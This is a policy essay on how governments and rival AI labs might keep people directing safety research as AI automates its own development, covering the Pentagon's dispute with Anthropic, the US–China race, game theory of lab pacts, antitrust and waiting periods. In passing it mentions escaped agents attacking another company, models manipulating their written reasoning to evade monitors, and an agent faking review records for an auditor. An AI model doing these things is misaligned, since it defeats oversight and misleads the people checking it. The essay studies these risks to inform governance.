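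On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

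Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The contract was worth less than two days of the company's recent spending on computing, so most of that loss must have come from other customers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* shows how a ban can spread. In it, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, which may be easier than policing which employees use Claude for which project. The losses have not ruined the company, however. Days after the appeals court ruled, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

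The Pentagon also found another supplier, OpenAI, and eventually agreed to a contract that allows autonomous "kill chains", according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to using lethal force.

This dispute was about the military use of finished models. The Pentagon made no demands about automating research, how Anthropic chose its safety projects, or who judged the results. The case does show that a government can punish a lab for a safety policy within ten days of making a demand, and that a rich lab can refuse and survive. It is weak evidence of whether a government would punish a lab for being slow, because a slow lab hasn't refused anything and the Pentagon could buy a newer model from someone else.

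The ruling could still matter for research because the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. A lab whose human reviewers can hold back a new model, or withdraw one that misbehaves, has a similar power over its customers. The court didn't consider such a case, and Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. But if the majority's reading survives, a defence secretary could try to treat careful reviewers as a supply risk.

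### Other means of pressure

The dispute involved contracts, a ban, public accusations and a deal with a rival. The table adds the other main ways governments can apply pressure and shows how each could affect a lab that keeps people in charge of safety research.

| Means | Past use in the United States | Possible effect on human-directed research |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Buying models for the military | A lab that waits for its reviewers offers an older model and loses the bid |
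| Procurement bans | Excluding Claude from Pentagon systems | A safety policy also costs the lab customers outside government |
| Defense Production Act | Ventilators in 2020, reports on AI safety tests from 2023 | Government orders come first, and reviewers have to meet the government's deadline |
| Export policy | Keeping the best chips from China | Chinese rivals slow down, so American reviewers have more time |
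| Energy policy | Faster permits for data centres | Labs wait less for experiments, so waiting for people matters more |
| Public threats | Accusing Anthropic of endangering American lives | Customers and investors may leave before the government takes any formal step |
| Support for a rival | Giving OpenAI a contract on terms that Anthropic refused | A less cautious lab gains money and influence |

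The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets presidents make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Biden used it in 2023 to encourage caution, by making AI developers report safety tests of their largest models. A president might also use it to demand a model by a certain date. It is less clear whether courts would let a president tell a lab to skip its own reviews.

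Even energy policy, which looks harmless by comparison and which labs welcome, can make human direction slow a lab down more, relative to full automation, by helping the lab build. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres. In the earlier example, where experiments took 30% of the original time and people took 10%, human direction made research take 1.3 times as long as full automation. If enough new chips halved the time spent on experiments, that factor would rise to 1.6.

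### The White House and the case for speed

The White House has put pressure on careful labs mainly by declining to restrain their competitors. Basu reported that six companies signed an accord there on September 29 that relies on them to police themselves, and that Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Trump had said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also has an economic reason, since a slowdown at a few labs could hurt the whole economy. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year.

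David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies get a government to regulate in their interest instead of the public's. The charge is plausible, since a slowdown could keep smaller competitors from catching up with the leading labs. But Amodei's rules are for frontier labs, so Anthropic would have to obey them immediately and a small start-up might never have to, and the rules could still be good even if they benefit Anthropic.

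The national-security argument for speed is more serious. The Center for AI Safety cites a finding that Project Maven, an American military AI system, already lets 20 people do targeting work that used to take 2,000. A country with much better AI than its rival might be able to break into the rival's networks, or plan attacks faster than the rival can respond. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued that the country with the most computing power can train the best systems and run the experiments that lead to better ones, so its lead is likely to reinforce itself. If AI starts to build its own successors, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

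China is close enough behind the United States in AI to make slowing down worrying. Its best models trail American ones by several months or more, as Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If American labs slowed down, China wouldn't have to follow, and nobody could easily check whether it had. The first AI able to do great damage might then come from a Chinese lab that took less care. Even someone who cared only about safety could fear that outcome, because the danger would remain and American reviewers would have no say over it.

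Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, it contrasts a future in which America has protected its advantage in computing power with one in which Chinese companies have caught up. It thinks talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed in the first. It recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI, but none of these requires an American lab to stop having people judge its safety research.

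The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the premise of the argument for speed, that whoever reaches AGI first wins. The argument also holds only if the winner controls what it has built, which is what human-directed safety research is supposed to establish.

### Forethought's reply

Parrack's essay for Forethought concludes that the United States probably has room to slow down. Parrack argues that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten and said it was growing.

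The national ratio doesn't translate directly into research speed. Parrack compares a leading American lab with a Chinese lab whose models are equally capable, and estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its research chips. If it instead used twice as many chips as its rival, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast on the same curve, and it would extend its lead while using more than 40% of its research chips for safety and security.

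Parrack also counts the chips that run finished models. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times more left over than China to run AI workers and cyber defences. Even if four American labs each matched China's research separately, the United States would have 14 times more left over.

The 1.9-fold estimate gives a rough limit on how much human direction an American lab could keep without falling behind a fully automated Chinese lab. If people slowed all its research by a factor of 1.3, as in the example with slow experiments, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab. If they slowed it by a factor of 5.9, as in the example without slow experiments, it would quickly fall behind. If AI were fifty times faster than people and nothing else slowed the research, the lab could keep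 pace only if people did less than 2% of the original work. These limits apply when the rest of a lab's research waits for its human judges. If only the safety research is slow, the lab's lead over China hardly changes.

Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. That may be true of modest testing and reporting rules, but it is harder to believe of a policy that could make research take six times as long.

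Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If an American lab had 3.5 times as many chips as each of four Chinese labs, the four together would still have more than the American lab. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the amount of computing power a country can concentrate in one lab matters more than its national total. It judges that China has access to enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000, and possibly to keep up as American labs move to 500,000. But if the trend continues, one frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, which would make China's overall shortage much harder to overcome.

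Export controls might also fail while American labs were holding back. Parrack's curve implies that if Chinese labs doubled their computing power, the American lab's speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. Such a failure seems the most worrying of the three possibilities, because a policy of slower research could last for years, while export rules can change after one summit. In November the Commerce Department tightened limits on chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips under licence. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of them and was probably many years behind in making its own.

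American chips can also help Chinese developers without being sent to China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage helps Chinese models spread. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining with China over chip export controls and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely.

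Parrack also worries that the United States could lose its lead by accident, because American officials can't see China's unreleased models and might notice too late. But the United States would still have its chips. With them, a lab that found itself three months behind and returned to full speed, at 1.9 times its rival's pace, would catch up in a little over three months. That wouldn't help if the rival had already started a much faster process of self-improvement.

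Chips do not protect a lead from theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or steal their weights overnight, and sees extra time to improve security as a reason to slow down. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI explains that a shortcut lets a lab with less computing power catch up only if it helps that lab much more than it helps the leader. Copying seems to meet that condition, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

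### Whether the lead is long enough

The AI Futures Project agrees that China is short of chips. Its *Why America Wins* forecasts a crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when China's main chipmaker will still be behind and Chinese labs will probably rely partly on smuggling. But the group doubts that a national lead would provide enough time. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The group's preferred Plan A therefore depends on an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

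The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, considers the possibility that the United States could slow down alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. It points out that the need for global coordination depends on the assumption that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

Forethought and the AI Futures Project disagree less than they seem to. A lab that can work 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival can slow to just over half speed indefinitely without losing any of its lead. If it slows further, its lead shrinks. Extra computing power is therefore enough to keep the lab ahead if safety requires it to work at about half speed, but not if safety requires it to nearly stop for several years. Human direction may only halve the lab's speed at first but nearly stop it later, because it slows research more as AI gets faster.

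### What China has said

China may not be racing towards the same goal. Chan testified that its policymakers want to use AI widely in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, rather than to reach AGI. During his September visit to Washington, President Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

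If Chan is right, slowing down is less dangerous for the United States than the national-security argument assumes. But these statements are weak evidence about what Chinese companies would do with a chance to take the lead. Chan also notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and a government that isn't aiming for AGI today could change its mind after one American breakthrough. In that remark, Xi didn't say whether people or AI should direct research inside a lab.

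### Governments that ask for human control

The United States and China have taken small steps together on AI. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). The two governments used almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Officials had earlier discussed early warnings of possible threats (*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, Hürriyet Daily News). But the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

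An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could keep either government from wrongly concluding that the other had ordered an attack, which would be a dangerous mistake. If escaped agents from an American lab attacked a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack. The channel wouldn't slow anyone's research or show either side how the other's labs make decisions. The talks might go further. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

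In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said competition between the countries would not affect the agreement, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Eight months earlier, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic partly for refusing to let Claude be used in autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon mainly wanted the government, rather than a supplier, to set the limits. A government with that view might accept human control of safety research as its own rule but resist the same rule from a lab.

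Britain has made the broadest public appeal. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. That order avoids slowing British companies alone, but it delays a law that Britain could pass without other countries' consent. Such a law could apply directly to at least one frontier lab, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters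 in London.

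## Agreements between rival labs

Labs could agree among themselves to keep people in charge of safety research, without waiting for a law. If every leading lab did this, none would fall behind the others because of it. But each would still gain by secretly handing the decisions to AI while its rivals kept their word, so the deal would hold only if labs expected cheating to leave them worse off.

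### When a deal holds

Suppose two labs promise each other to keep people in charge. Each month, a lab gets one of three payoffs:

- T if it cheats while the other lab keeps the promise
- R if both keep the promise
- P if both automate and race openly

T is the largest and P the smallest. The other lab takes k months to detect cheating, after which both race for good. Each lab values a payoff at δ times what it would be worth a month earlier, where δ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. A cheat gets T for k months and P from then on, while a lab that keeps its promise gets R every month. Adding up the two streams shows that the promise holds if:

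δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, a delay of six months gives 0.53, just enough, and a delay of seven gives 0.48, too little. Each lab therefore has to find out within six months if the other cheats. Because human direction slows research more as AI gets faster, the reward for cheating will probably grow. If T rose to 9, the labs would have only two months.

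The threat to race permanently is hard to believe, since racing also hurts the lab that kept its word. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter cheating. In the first example, if the rival detects cheating after three months and both labs then race openly for five months before returning to the deal, the lab that cheated loses more than it gained.

No punishment works if the cheat has already won. Recursive self-improvement might turn a few months of cheating into a lead that nobody could ever close. Let w be the chance that this has happened by the time the rival finds out. A cheat that has won keeps getting T, so the condition becomes:

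δ^k × (1 − w) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Chance that the cheat has already won (w) | Longest delay in detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 10% | 5 months |
| 25% | 3 months |
| 40% | 1 month |
| Above 50% | None is short enough |

Fast detection helps more than the table suggests, because it also gives a cheating lab less time to win. Still, a deal that works while leads are small and temporary could collapse just before a lead became permanent. If both labs knew which month would decide the race, neither would fear punishment afterwards, so both would cheat in that month. Since both would expect this, they would have no reason to keep the deal in the month before, or in any earlier month. Real labs don't know the date, which helps, but a lab that believes its next model will be decisive has little to fear from its rivals' reaction.

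### What the labs have offered so far

Leading labs have not announced any deal to keep people in charge of safety research. They have produced a letter, several essays and an accord at the White House, most of which are about the speed of AI development or the safeguards around it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, now has 1,386 signatures from lab employees. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the letter does not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed the letter, but it does not commit any lab to anything.

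The statement could still make a deal easier to reach. In a stag hunt, each lab holds back only if it expects the others to, so it matters what the labs know about one another's wishes. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Signatures alone can achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The signatures on the new statement are better evidence of what the labs want, because they come from the labs' own leaders and staff.

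Anthropic had come closer to an offer in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. The statement has the conditional form that a repeated game calls for, but it was an expectation rather than a promise, and it concerned the pace of development, not who directs the research.

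Pachocki came closest to asking for human direction. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is keeping people part of the process of improvement. But he didn't specify what they would do, and someone who approves a summary once a week is arguably still part of the process. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs have "shared safety bars", which they would have to clear before continuing development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

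The bars would be hard to set. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less dependable. One reason is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. A bar that required labs to show they could monitor a model this way might become harder to meet with each new generation of models, and labs would be tempted to lower it.

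Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

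These steps would require labs to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and would let outsiders confirm that they had. They would not require people to judge the research. If "unchecked" meant not checked by a person, the second step would come close to requiring human direction, but if an AI reviewer counted as a check, a fully automated lab could comply.

The [White House] Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these documents that companies have jointly signed. President Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

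1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company acts on them.

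The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. None of the accord's four layers covers who chooses safety projects or judges their results. The board committee does put people at the end of the process, but AI could have written everything they read. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could write one for human review.

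Altman has also moved towards supporting limits. In July he said that labs might have to pace development so that society could adapt to new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On November 30 he and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

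Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, over N of them, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. An outsider with access to the model could quickly measure its perplexity on secret text, which would shorten the time needed to detect cheating.

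On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of text. It would therefore be an obvious use for the chips of a lab that had reached its limit. More reinforcement learning could also make models less safe. Pachocki himself warned that enough training on very hard goals can teach a model to bend apparently aligned reasoning to reach them.

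Even perfect measurements of the model would not show who did the research, so a lab could reach each limit with fully automated research. The proposal would protect human direction of research only if the labs made it one of the safeguards required to go beyond a limit.

### The antitrust problem

American law may forbid some of the deals that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be agreeing when not to develop and release their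 products.

The legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and tells the other labs, which then pause similar work until it is safe to resume. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, but one lab's failed test would still delay another lab's product.

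The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of agreements about human direction:

| What the labs do | Likely risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to have people judge its safety research | Low, because they have agreed nothing |
| They agree on how people should review results, but releases don't wait | Moderate, since they still compete freely on products |
| Each gives the same auditor power to halt its work | Higher, because one lab's result can delay another's product |
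| They agree not to train new models until human reviewers catch up | Highest, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

A rule that never delays a release would therefore be easiest to defend in court, but it would let safety research fall behind the models on sale. Labs also need notice, inspections and penalties to deter cheating, but Felstead points out that these features help prove that an agreement exists.

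Courts may not accept safety as a defense for an agreement between rivals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

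On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company (SpaceXAI in the complaint), alleging that they had agreed to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some talks would need a government waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

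The part of the case that relies on executives praising the same essay looks weak, because they may merely share an opinion. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though its strength would depend largely on what they had discussed. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. On their reading, the law lets a lab slow down alone, which is the hardest kind of restraint to keep up, but forbids it from agreeing with rivals to slow down together so that it doesn't fall behind.

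### What the government could do about it

The smallest remedy would be for the government to review a particular plan. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge their plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. General guidance could also explain when courts should weigh an agreement to pause under the rule of reason. Felstead reports that the two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

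More of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favoured guidance than any other option. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could handle the problem under existing law. But a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not stop consumers from suing, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

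An antitrust exemption would give labs stronger protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, addresses how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. A software industry group said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that the bill would let companies collaborate on several kinds of risk, including loss of control. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

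A related, more detailed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require companies to notify the Attorney General and the FTC of a joint delay or limitation, name the specific security risk and describe the restriction's scope. The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company would have to raise it after being sued and show that it qualified. A deal to keep humans directing safety research would fit these requirements poorly, because labs could easily name a particular weakness in a model but might struggle to present "AI may judge safety research badly" as a specific security risk.

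A statute requiring human direction would largely remove the problem, since companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The White House accord is voluntary, so it can't give them this protection. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The proposals now before Congress mostly concern evaluations and dangerous models.

It is uncertain how much antitrust law holds the labs back. Just Security calls fear of it a central reason that developers don't collaborate on these risks or make sure they take enough time to vet new models. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already working together without an exemption. The law is probably a bigger obstacle to a detailed agreement with penalties than to conversations about safety, and the repeated game requires a detailed agreement.

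### A clause for human direction

OpenAI already says that people direct its research, as Fortune (2026) reported. A direct agreement would turn that description into a duty. A clause might read:

1. People decide which safety questions the lab studies each quarter, whether a safety result is sound enough to rely on, and whether to change a model's training, release or permissions because of it.
2. A named employee makes each decision. That person may use AI to find and summarise evidence but must examine some of the original evidence, must not have run the project, and must not earn a bonus for an on-time release.
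3. Before the decision takes effect, the employee records the evidence examined, the part AI played, the reasons for the decision and any colleague's objection.
4. The lab does not use a new safety method in training a frontier model until someone has approved it in this way.
5. An outside auditor reads a random sample of the records each month and tells the other labs only whether the lab has complied.
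6. If a lab breaks the clause, the others may suspend their own duties for five months.
7. The clause sets a minimum. Any lab may do more, and any lab may join on the same terms.

In the deception project, this clause would require someone outside the team to read some of the test conversations and write down why the new training method seemed to work. If that took three weeks, the lab could still start training its next model on time without the method. The fourth rule therefore causes less delay than banning all training until reviewers catch up, and it may be easier to defend in court. It is also weaker, because a lab could train a more dangerous model before its best safety method was approved.

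A monthly sample could catch a careless lab quickly. If the lab skipped the review for 5% of its decisions and the auditor read 30 records a month, the auditor would have a 79% chance of finding at least one gap in the first month and a 99% chance within three. With the payoffs used earlier, a five-month suspension would then be enough to deter cheating. But those odds hold only if a skipped review leaves a visible gap. An agent could write a convincing record of a review that never happened, and the auditor would need access to staff and computer logs to find out.

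Labs would also look for ways around the definitions. A lab could call a project capabilities research, or split a result into findings that each seemed too minor to review. The agreement could prevent much of this by covering any evidence a lab uses to argue that a model is safe, whatever the lab calls the project. The auditor should keep the records secret, because rivals could use them to copy research and a court might see sharing them as further evidence of collusion.

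### Who gains and who is left out

Critics think such agreements would mainly protect the companies that sign them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration to what it calls a request for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request "a ruse".

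It is reasonable to suspect that these agreements would reduce competition, since labs that slowed down together could spend less on chips and still charge the same for subscriptions. But an agreement that bound only its signatories would put them at a disadvantage against a start-up that had fully automated its research. The danger to competition grows if the leading labs persuade Congress to impose their rules on everyone. A small company with ten safety researchers might be unable to spare anyone for independent reviews, so the review requirement should grow with the computing power a lab uses.

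An agreement could also end competition over safety. If every lab did only what the clause required, none would attract staff or customers by doing more, and standards would stop rising at the agreed level. The seventh rule lets labs exceed the minimum, but rivals that meet every month might still discourage one another from doing it. Nick Rowley, the lawyer leading the *Buist* case, objects to private control itself and argues that agreements between powerful, profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to decide safety rules. A public auditor and published terms would partly address his objection, but the companies would still have written the terms.

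Labs outside the agreement are a more practical problem. Neither Schulman's company nor Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is among the six that signed the White House accord, although both men signed the July letter. No Chinese lab signed the accord either. Sutskever wrote in a comment on the letter that pacing works only if it is international. The Toda Peace Institute similarly criticizes Amodei's focus on democracies. It wants a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be fairer to countries without a frontier lab, but it would probably take far longer to create than a contract between four companies.

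How long signatories can ignore outsiders depends on their lead and on how much the agreement slows them. If the best outsider is six months behind and the signatories work at 80% of the outsider's speed, the outsider catches up in 30 months. If human direction makes all the signatories' research take 5.9 times as long, the outsider catches up in a little over seven months. The agreement could include a rule that suspends the signatories' duties when an outsider gets within, say, two months of them. That would make the agreement easier to join, but it would also give every signatory a reason to exaggerate how close the outsider was.

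## Waiting periods, compute caps and other rules

A law would bind every frontier lab in the country, including those that refused to join an agreement. Most of the rules under discussion would slow capabilities research, which could give people more time to judge a lab's safety research, but would not require the lab to have people do so. A law could keep new models out of research for a while, limit the chips used for research or the capability of the models doing it, or require a lab to show that a model is safe before going further.

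### Amodei's five principles

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated research. His November essay goes further. Amodei outlines a law based on five principles, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses a model's risks each time it starts training the model or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
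2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every lab admits them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A lab waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** A lab can't train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

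Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stronger laws, and he doesn't think a company should escape liability just because it complied with the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

The outline is tougher than a draft bill that Anthropic was showing lawmakers only weeks earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. A company gives up much less by publishing an essay than by lobbying for a strict bill, so Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

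### A waiting period for new models

Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its own successor without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt. He proposes the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

Suppose a lab finishes a model on March 1 and has to wait 90 days. The lab can sell the model immediately, but its capabilities researchers must keep using the previous one until May 30. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might try to avoid it by making many small improvements.

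*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as a loop in which better AI speeds up research after some delay. A waiting period lengthens that delay but doesn't stop the loop. If a lab builds a model every three months and each one makes research 20% faster, a three-month wait keeps researchers about one model behind, so their work takes at most 20% longer. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait could make the work take up to twice as long.

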